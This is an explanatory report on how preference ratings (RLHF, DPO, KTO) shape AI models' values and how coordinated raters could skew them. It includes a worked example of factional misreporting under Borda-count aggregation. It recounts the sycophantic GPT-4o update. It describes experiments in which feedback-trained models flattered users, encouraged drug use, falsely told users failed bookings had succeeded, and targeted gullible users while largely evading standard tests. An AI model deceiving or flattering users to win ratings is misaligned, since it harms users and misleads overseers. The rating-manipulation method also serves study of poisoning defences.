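# How crowdsourced ratings shape the values of AI models, and how coordinated raters can skew them

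## How ratings become model behaviour

A large language model produces text by predicting, one step at a time, what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, a stage they call pre-training. The pre-trained model writes fluently but is not yet a good assistant. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that it tends to reproduce whatever patterns were in its training text, including harmful and biased ones.

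Developers train a model further on people's judgements of its answers. A rater is anyone whose judgements they record, paid or not (called an "annotator" or "labeler" in much of the literature). Each recorded judgement is a preference rating, either that one answer is better than another or that an answer is good or bad. Developers crowdsource many of these ratings, meaning they collect them from large numbers of people, most of whom they have never met.

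Some ratings judge things that have a right answer, such as whether a piece of code runs. Others judge how an assistant should respond to a request for something dangerous or a question about abortion. For these, the ratings are often the closest thing the developer has to a standard. The raters' own values reach the model this way, and a group of raters may try to introduce theirs deliberately by agreeing beforehand how to vote. How well that could work depends on how the developer processes the ratings and uses them to train the model.

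### From one choice to a changed model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used it to turn the pretrained model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote example answers to prompts (the text users type in), and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked answers that the model had written, and these rankings were the preference ratings.

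*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. The training record contains the question, the chosen answer and the rejected one, but not the rater's reason. The rater may have cared about the right name, liked the caution or preferred a fuller reply, and one pair isn't enough to tell which.

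From many such records the developer trains a reward model, which gives any answer a score. It is usually a language model whose last layer, the part that picks words, the developer has swapped for one that puts out a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

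$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose 100 raters compare A with B, and 60 choose A. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the score gap that fits them is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. With a gap of 0.41, the formula gives A a 60% chance of being chosen. Only the gap affects this result, so scores of 0.41 and 0 predict the same choices as scores of 5.41 and 5.

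Few programmes collect 100 ratings of one pair of answers. The reward model learns from many different pairs and then scores answers that no rater saw, which is why ratings on one set of questions can change answers to another. For each rating, training raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the other. The size of this push is one minus the probability that the current scores gave to the rater's choice, so it is 0.1 for a choice they made 90% likely and 0.9 for one they made 10% likely. A rating that goes against most earlier ones therefore changes the scores more than one that agrees with them.

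InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt at once. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so 36 comparisons may be one person's view of nine answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that because the pairs within a ranking were so closely related, shuffling them in with all the others made the reward model overfit. They fed in each prompt's pairs together instead.

The last step is the reinforcement learning. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left to itself this process tends to find answers that exploit faults in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from the version they started with. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the formula for the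 point where reward and penalty balance:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π_ref is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, π* is the probability after training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and raters split 60 to 40 for A, as before, the result depends on β. With β at 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time when it gives either, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the model gives A 98% of the time. A modest majority among raters can therefore become a nearly uniform habit of the model, even if every rater is honest. These figures are for the theoretical optimum, which real training, with an imperfect reward model, only approximates.

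### Training on pairs or thumbs directly

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, removes the need for a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula above to show that an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is to give it than the starting model was, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so a developer can train the language model directly on the pairs. Training on each pair makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the adjustment is largest where the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), DPO did at least as well as the older method at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. It is also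 much simpler to run. The drawback for someone worried about slanted ratings is that they have no separate reward model to examine before the ratings reach the language model, although they can work out the implied scores afterwards by comparing the trained model with its starting point.

DPO still needs pairs of answers, but a user who taps a thumbs up or thumbs down has usually judged only one. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which can learn from each rating by itself. It is named after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. KTO measures how much more likely training has made an answer and compares that with a running average over the model's answers. A thumbs up pushes the answer above the average, a thumbs down pushes it below, and the push weakens once the answer is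 far from the average in either direction. The developer sets how much each kind of rating counts. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), both weights are 1 by default, so losses are weighted more heavily than gains only if the developer changes the settings. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one good and one bad example and found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, and that it could match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples.

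### Who supplies the ratings

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. It wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room. Their rankings covered about 33,000 prompts, and each rater did about a fortieth of the work on average. Two raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

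Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result reflected the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than any broader notion of human values. To check whether it reflected only those individuals, they trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of the raters. The models predicted the remaining fifth's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the raters in the training data. The drop is small, but all the raters belonged to the same screened team, so we can infer little from the test about people the team would never have hired.

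*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes an open project in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote both sides of conversations with an imaginary assistant, then labelled and ranked one another's messages. The published dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings, and its licence lets anyone train on it. When volunteers ranked the same replies differently, the organisers merged the rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule that builds a single order from the majority preference between each pair of replies.

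Kilcher and colleagues report that 89.1% of the contributors were male and that their median age was 26. These figures are less certain than they look, because they come from a survey that the organisers announced on the project's chat server. Only 270 people had answered it, about 2% of the volunteers and probably the keener ones. The records of the work itself are more reliable, and they show that a small number of heavy users supplied a significant share of the dataset. English and Spanish dominate it. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the amount of Spanish to well-known figures in the Spanish machine-learning community who had publicised the project. Their recommendation was enough to change the make-up of the pool, whether or not they meant to slant anything.

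To police the site, the organisers gave contributors points when others rated their work well, and gave moderators a "Trollboard" showing which users had drawn the most negative labels, reports and down-votes. Because both tools depend on other volunteers' votes, they should work well against a lone troll but less well against a group whose members vote for one another.

Ordinary users outnumber any hired team of raters, but few of them rate anything. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta used the heart reactions that people can leave in the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. To get a usable signal, the team built a training set of a million messages and raised the share of hearted ones to 10%. The reward model therefore learned from at most 100,000 distinct hearts, and each counts over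 a hundred times more, relative to the unhearted messages, than it would in raw traffic.

Han and colleagues then trained a Llama model against this reward model and two others, for helpfulness and safety, which they had built from expert raters' judgements. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and tried weights of 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the 0.1 weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the 0.3 weight raised it by 28%. The model's tone also became more positive and bubbly. When the team pushed too hard for hearts, the model began ending replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The signal was also biased against refusals, even appropriate ones, because people seldom give a refusal a heart.

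Arenas collect votes from anyone who visits. On Chatbot Arena, which researchers at Berkeley opened in 2023 and later renamed LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The operators turn the votes into a public ranking. Liu and colleagues observe that these comparisons have the same paired structure as reward model training. But the votes rank finished models, so they affect behaviour less directly. They influence it when a developer tunes a model to place well, chooses among candidate versions by their rank, or trains on votes the operators have released.

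### What developers say about user feedback

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an April 2025 post, OpenAI said it teaches its models to apply the principles in its Model Spec, a published document on how they should behave, partly through users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The following month, in *Expanding on sycophancy*, it added that an update of 25 April had introduced these ratings from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal. OpenAI thought that this signal, combined with other changes, may have helped to make the model sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree. It did not give the signal's weight relative to the others, which an outsider would need in order to judge how much a coordinated rating campaign could affect the model.

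OpenAI explains in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it further trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out. If someone who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still use the whole conversation around it for training. OpenAI last updated the public version of these terms in March 2026. According to OpenAI, organisations that build on its models have a separate setting that lets their members submit a thumbs down together with the conversation up to that point.

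Ratings can also steer a product without being used to train it. Before a release, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Han and colleagues propose something similar at Meta, using the average score from their heart model, alongside other checks, to decide which versions of the chatbot to release. Across ten versions, that score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that live users then gave. Slanted ratings could therefore affect which model a company releases, even if the model was never trained on them.

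Unlike OpenAI, Meta's researchers published the weights they used, but they redacted the actual rates of hearts. They also acknowledge that user feedback is sometimes adversarial. Light filtering of unsafe examples had helped only marginally, so they left adversarial examples in the training data and relied on the safety reward to counter the harm. That may be enough for ratings that reward dangerous answers, but it doesn't protect against a slant that breaks no safety rule, such as a political one. The paper covers experiments on Llama models from 2025 and is not evidence of how Meta trains its later models.

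### What else shapes a model's values

A slant in a finished model can come from pre-training rather than from ratings. Pre-training gives the model its first tendencies, and the drift penalty in RLHF keeps it close to its starting point.

Researchers who rate nothing themselves can still influence the feedback by writing the raters' guidelines. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) make this point in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, a review of 95 articles on human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, told the same contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when they rated for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

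In AI feedback, a language model replaces the human rater. It judges answers against principles that people have written, and its judgments are used in training as a human's would be. Kirk and colleagues cite a 2022 project by Bai and colleagues, at the developer Anthropic, in which people wrote a "constitution" and a model applied it. This removes the crowd from that part of the training and shifts influence to whoever writes the principles and to the judging model, which may have picked up leanings from human ratings in its own training. For mathematics and code, developers can also use rewards that a program checks automatically, but nobody has such a check for contested questions of values.

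How much say raters should have depends on their role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule them freely. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public. Their role also affects how to interpret disagreement between them. InstructGPT's raters disagreed on roughly 27% of comparisons. If they were extending OpenAI's judgement, that disagreement is noise that better instructions should reduce, but if they were speaking for a population, it is part of what the ratings were meant to record.

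## Estimating how far ratings can move a model's values

Ratings have changed a widely used model at least once without anyone trying to skew them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which 500 million people then used each week. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too eager to please. The episode shows that ordinary users' ratings can push a model in that direction, but measuring the size of the effect requires experiments that vary the ratings and hold the rest of the training fixed.

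### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added the thumbs ratings and also changed the model's memory of its users and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

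For example, suppose the main signal puts a frank answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, while the thumbs ratings put the flattering answer 3 points ahead. If the thumbs ratings carry a fifth of the total weight, the frank answer wins by 0.8 to 0.6. If they carry three tenths, the flattering answer wins by 0.9 to 0.7. This modest change in the weights reverses what the model learns to do, even though users' tastes stay the same.

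OpenAI didn't say how much sycophancy rose, and it didn't describe a version of the update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. We therefore can't tell how much of the change came from the ratings.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. Part of the problem was that the user trial also relied partly on thumbs ratings, and a model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a trial that counts them.

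By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics looked good. OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

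### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied user feedback without the other changes that complicate the GPT-4o case. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its answers. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the ratings with KTO, which can learn from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes, and then collected new conversations with the updated model.

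The experiments covered four kinds of conversation, and in all of them the simulated users tended to reward bad answers. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave it good ratings if it encouraged them. In the second, they asked for help with a booking that was bound to fail, but they couldn't see the error. The other two involved advice on a risky choice and questions about politics.

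Within a few rounds the model was encouraging drug use and telling people that failed bookings had succeeded. It left out the dangers of risky choices and agreed with political views, however extreme, although it had been fairly sycophantic about politics from the start. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice. It could tell them apart because each conversation included a description of the user, and the susceptible users were described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the researchers removed gullibility from the descriptions.

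This means an honest majority of raters may not dilute the influence of a bad minority. The other 98% of ratings shaped how the model answered the other 98% of users, but did not override the minority's ratings in the minority's own conversations. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are usually safer, because the model has no information about the person who will judge its answer. That protection is weaker when raters judge their own conversations, since what they write may reveal who they are.

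Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change in the harmful models, and none when only 2% of therapy users were susceptible. Adding ordinary safety data improved the models' test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the training set. The team also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of the trip.

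These results depend on users whom the researchers designed to reward bad answers. The experiment therefore shows how such feedback affects a model in training, but not how much of it a real product receives, because the researchers had no data on how many real people rate this way. They also call the risky-advice setting unrealistic, and the models date from 2024.

### Whether it matters who rates

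Developers have some choice over who rates their models, and the best-known evidence on whether that choice changes the outcome comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), the source of the South African president example. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and score the answers from 1 to 100. They encouraged people to raise subjects that were important to them or controversial where they lived. The models are long out of date, so their rankings are only of historical interest.

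The rankings depended on who was rating. Among raters in the United States, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places from its overall position. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model fell seven places among raters in Asia, and a Mistral model of the same size rose seven among raters in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because even random samples of 100 people gave noticeably different rankings. The rankings also depended on the subject. Anthropic's Claude 2 did well when people could talk about anything and worse when the researchers asked them to discuss controversial topics. But people still disagreed when they asked nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists.

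Kirk and colleagues then simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody. They drew groups of up to 100 people at random, let each group pick its favourite model, and checked how well that choice suited the population the group came from. Smaller groups were more likely to choose badly. Groups drawn only from men tended to leave other people worse off than groups drawn from everyone. In the American sample, groups of 100 white participants chose models that were better for the population on average than those chosen by representative groups of the same size, but worse for people who weren't white. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a given American's first choice when shown beside three others.

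These were choices among finished models, but Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on different groups' ratings in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. Their 1,095 participants, from the United States and Germany, each rated five answers to gender-related questions on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. The percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than differences in average score.

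Ali and colleagues took equal numbers of ratings from the groups they were comparing and trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on each set. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on White raters' ratings scored 4.7 points better on the same measure than those trained on Black raters', and models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better on toxicity than those trained on men's.

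These effects are small, and people within each group disagreed a lot. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. The lower result for conservatives and Black raters may reflect the higher marks they gave the original answers, which would leave less contrast between good and bad for the model to learn from. Emotional awareness also doesn't measure political opinion, so the study doesn't show whether the models became more liberal or conservative.

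Ali and colleagues reported larger figures for the design of the task. Training on every rater's judgement reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on the majority verdict, and five-point ratings reduced it by about 22% more than yes-or-no ratings. These figures are relative improvements, while the group effects are in percentage points, so we can't compare their sizes directly. Still, an owner who records which group rated but not how the question was presented could easily mistake an effect of the form for an effect of the raters.

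*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) provides a sharper test of values. It uses the Integrated Values Survey, which covers representative samples of people in 92 countries. For 100 respondents in each of 20 countries, the researchers had language models turn the survey answers into questions for an assistant, each with two answers, one that the respondent would presumably prefer and one they would reject. This produced about 500,000 preference pairs, although no respondent rated an AI's answer. The researchers then used DPO to train separate versions of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on pairs from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

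To measure the effect, they gave each version 900 dilemmas, such as whether to pay bonuses equally or by merit. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 7 on nine cultural scales, and they compared the results with each country's scores in GLOBE, an older survey of middle managers. Training clearly worked, reducing the average error by 15.7% for Japan, 27.7% for India and amounts in between for the other countries, but at least 72% of the original error remained in every case. Simply telling the model which country the user came from reduced the error by 1.4% to 6.3%, which could have been chance.

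When 104 people in India, Brazil and Japan compared the trained and original versions, they had a 66% chance of choosing the trained one as more typical of their country's values. The result for Brazil alone was not statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues had chosen the 36 questions on which the two versions' automated scores differed most, so people would probably notice less of a difference in ordinary use.

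The five trained versions also showed only about 18% of the variation found between the countries they were meant to match. Training the model to imitate the preferred answers, without showing it the rejected ones, raised this to 30%. Answers on gender equality hardly changed on average, and those on humane orientation, roughly how much a society values kindness and generosity, moved further from the target. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the model's existing safety training may make it harder to shift toward less egalitarian answers, but they did not test this.

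### Why some values stay put

Ratings can only teach a model about differences between the answers that raters see. If both answers to a question about immigration take the same side, a rater who picks the clearer one teaches the model little about which side to take. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that such pairs are common in the standard public datasets. They asked Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on 11 contested topics at several points during training, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was for, against or neutral on the topic.

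The biggest changes came before any preference training, during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. Training one Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI model, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of that stage. When the same model was trained instead on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, its share of answers supporting immigration rose by 15 points. Whoever writes or selects the example answers may influence a model's positions more than the people who later rate its output.

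The researchers next trained models on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, with three methods. PPO is the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning against a reward model, and SimPO is a simpler relative of DPO that doesn't compare the model being trained with its starting version. The share of supportive answers changed as follows, in percentage points.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
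|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these shifts as low. Some are, but a 27-point rise is large for a dataset not designed to change views on climate change. DPO's small figures also hide some movement, since neutral answers on all three topics fell by 10 to 13 points and opposition rose by 6 to 10. The same ratings can evidently have quite different effects under different algorithms. When the team built pairs of answers that took clearly different positions, preference training did reshape the model's values, again in ways that depended on the method.

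Pre-training also limits how far ratings can move a model's values, even within the reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that a reward model keeps some leanings of the language model it is built on. They had ten leading reward models score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success". Those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", more than the Llama models did. In an earlier comparison, one reward model had preferred "freedom" and another "love", although the same developer had trained both on the same ratings.

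The team then trained its own Llama and Gemma reward models on identical data. The gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. It remained after about 77,000 preference pairs, and reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000. Even that many did not close the gap between either family and Qwen, a third family of models. For comparison, the rankings behind InstructGPT come to at least 198,000 pairs, though many overlap.

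The 100,000 figure comes from two small models, one kind of value and mostly single-word answers, so it is not a general threshold. A clear gap remained between two other reward models after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a method that preserves more of the original language model. Christian and colleagues compared the underlying language models and found that the difference between the Llama and Gemma families generally grew with size, up to 70 billion parameters. Shifting a larger model may therefore take more ratings, but they did not train large reward models to test this.

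Reward models can also share leanings. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven open reward models with American opinion surveys covering 60 demographic groups. Some models matched people's opinions more closely overall than others did, but the groups tended to fall in a similar order from closest match to furthest. The models came closest to Southerners and people with less formal education. Elle found no evidence that instructions in the prompt could steer them away from their biases.

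Elle measured how closely the reward models' scores matched each group's answers, which doesn't show that Southerners supplied the ratings. A reward model that spreads its scores fairly evenly over the possible answers will most closely match whichever group is most divided, even if its scores don't reflect any group's views. The ordering of the groups also describes reward models from 2023, not current ones.

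### Writing principles instead of rating answers

People can also influence a model by helping to write the principles it follows. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried this in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023). About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Anthropic trained one model on the resulting constitution and another on its own. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias across nine categories, such as age and disability. The two models did about equally well at language and mathematics and had similar political leanings.

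In its first post about the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it was exploring "democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world on how OpenAI's models should behave. Their views largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI revised parts of the document where they did not. The revisions are evidence that public input changed the document, but they don't measure any change in the model.

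Both exercises involved fewer people than PRISM, but each person could have a more direct effect, because an accepted principle can apply to every relevant conversation. A rating concerns one or two answers and affects others only through what the model generalises from it. Anyone can also read a constitution and object to a line in it, whereas nobody can read 100,000 preference pairs and see straight away which values they favour.

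### What a programme owner can expect

Ratings are likely to change a model's manner before they change its opinions. Almost any two answers differ a little in warmth, length or readiness to agree, so nearly every rating carries some information about these traits. The GPT-4o update and Meta's experiment with hearts, in which the chatbot turned bubbly, both fit this pattern. An owner who uses thumbs ratings should expect the model to become somewhat more flattering even if no group is trying to make it so.

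For contested opinions, the owner can learn a lot from the answers before looking at the raters. If paired answers about abortion nearly always take the same position, different raters will have little chance to change what the model says about it. The choice of raters matters much more if the answers often take opposite positions. Agarwal and colleagues' reductions of 16% to 28% are a useful but rough guide to that second case. They apply to one small model and to pairs written specifically to express values, which will be far less common in an ordinary programme.

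Leanings from pre-training are harder to change. Many will probably remain after training on 20,000 pairs, and the same raters may produce different values on a different base model. Guidelines and safety training may also hold some values in place, as they perhaps did for gender equality in PLURAL. But this depends on how much weight they have in training. OpenAI's main reward signal, for example, limited sycophancy only until other changes weakened it.

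Training can also move opinions that nobody asked raters about. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of a model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer teams from the South. He expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both gave political answers that differed greatly from the original model's, but they usually changed in similar ways, with no clear liberal or conservative lean. Keeping political questions out of a rating programme therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's political answers won't change.

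## Why raters push a view, and when that is manipulation

Most raters have little reason to slant their ratings, because the work pays modestly or not at all and one rating seldom changes much. Those most likely to try have something at stake beyond the rating itself.

### What raters stand to gain

Some people want to influence ratings so that models behave well, as they see it. One contributor to a public discussion forum, concerned about AI safety, proposed placing adverts on sites used by people who rate for a living. The adverts would link to short guides on how ratings affect a model, stressing caution about harmful content and alertness to subtle bias. The contributor expected this to reach far more raters than placing a few safety advocates in rating jobs, but acknowledged that it would be difficult or impossible to check whether the adverts worked, and that raters might see them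 as ideological interference. To address that last concern, the contributor suggested presenting the campaign in positive, professional terms, though its purpose would still be to influence ratings. Nothing suggests that anyone has run the campaign.

Political groups have a similar motive, since chatbots answer questions about abortion and immigration for millions of voters. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of raters who misreport their preferences to promote narratives they favour. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists preventing users and raters from steering models towards partisan behaviour among the field's unsolved problems. Both papers discuss this as a possibility, and there seems to be no documented case of a party or campaign organising raters.

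A company might also want an assistant to recommend its products, and a developer might want its model to rank above a competitor's in an arena, where a high rank is good publicity. Either could ask its staff to vote accordingly, but there seems to be no confirmed case of a company doing so.

Arena rankings also attract gamblers. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if a particular event happens. In one such market, traders bet on which company would have the highest-scoring text model on Chatbot Arena at noon, US Eastern Time, on 30 November 2025. About 1,300 traders made nearly 10,000 trades, worth $514,000 in total. One of them paid $35 for 35,000 shares in an outcome priced as almost impossible. At the usual payout of a dollar a share, they would have been worth $35,000 if it had happened. Small differences in score mattered, because only the ranking at the time of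 the check counted and a tie went to the company that came first in the alphabet. The trading record doesn't show whether any of the traders also voted in the arena.

Paid raters usually have a different incentive. Someone paid by the task earns more by finishing sooner, whichever answer they choose. This gives them a reason to judge by whatever is quickest to see, such as length or a confident tone, but no reason to favour one side of a political question. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that working conditions may bias paid raters' ratings.

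Careless ratings can still push a model in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that raters' inconsistencies in two datasets were systematic and did not cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The paper attributes this to people often answering without a settled opinion or reading the same question differently. A slant in the ratings is therefore weak evidence that anyone intended it.

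### Why a false rating can pay

Raters who do want to move a model can sometimes achieve more by misreporting their opinions than by stating them. The reason lies in how the Bradley-Terry model combines ratings from people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that fitting it to their pooled ratings ranks the answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred over the possible answers:

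$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of possible answers, and p(a, b) is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers a to b, with p(a, a) set to one half. The name comes from a voting rule devised by the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it, and the candidate with the most points wins. The two versions put candidates in the same order.

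The result holds because training adjusts the scores until the number of wins the model predicts for each answer matches the number that answer actually got. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answer with the most wins must end up with the highest score. The theorem assumes unlimited ratings, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real programmes satisfy these conditions only roughly, but in a small simulation the learned scores followed the Borda count closely.

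Voting theorists have long known that Borda's rule can reward voters for misreporting their preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives the following rankings of three options by 23 voters. We can treat the options as three answers to a contested question.

| Number of raters | First | Second | Last |
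|---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

If everyone is honest, C wins with 25 points, B gets 24 and A gets 20. Now suppose some of the nine raters who like B best still put it first but rank C, its main rival, last, even though they prefer C to A. Each of them moves one point from C to A.

| B supporters who rank C last | A | B | C | Winner |
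|---:|---:|---:|---:|:---:|
| 0 | 20 | 24 | 25 | C |
| 2 | 22 | 24 | 23 | B |
| 3 | 23 | 24 | 22 | B |
| 5 | 25 | 24 | 20 | A |
| 9 | 29 | 24 | 16 | A |

B wins if two or three of its supporters submit false rankings. If five or more do, the winner is A, the answer that all nine of them like least. The faction therefore needs to coordinate how many of its members misreport. The only false judgement is the one between A and C, so a check for raters who rank B too highly would miss it.

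B's total stays at 24 throughout. The faction's gain depends on how hard the developer trains the model towards high scores. Suppose the starting model gives the three answers equally often and the drift penalty β is 0.1, as in the earlier example. With honest ratings, the trained model gives C 62% of the time, B 35% and A 3%. With two false rankings, it gives B 53%, C 30% and A 17%. The faction's favourite, B, becomes the most common answer, but its least favourite, A, also becomes much more common. With β at 1, the faction would have done better to rank honestly, because B barely gains while about four percentage points move from C to A.

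*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions under which raters gain nothing by misreporting their preferences under RLHF. Raters must choose without randomness, so that they can report which answer is better but not by how much, and the same mix of raters must judge every question. RLHF then has the same effect, on average, as picking one rater at random and following that person's choices. A false rating matters only if the rater who gave it is picked, and that rater then gets a result they did not want. This result applies to a model that reproduces the split among its raters. If a developer trains hard towards the top-scoring answer, as in the example with β at 0.1, raters again have an incentive to misreport.

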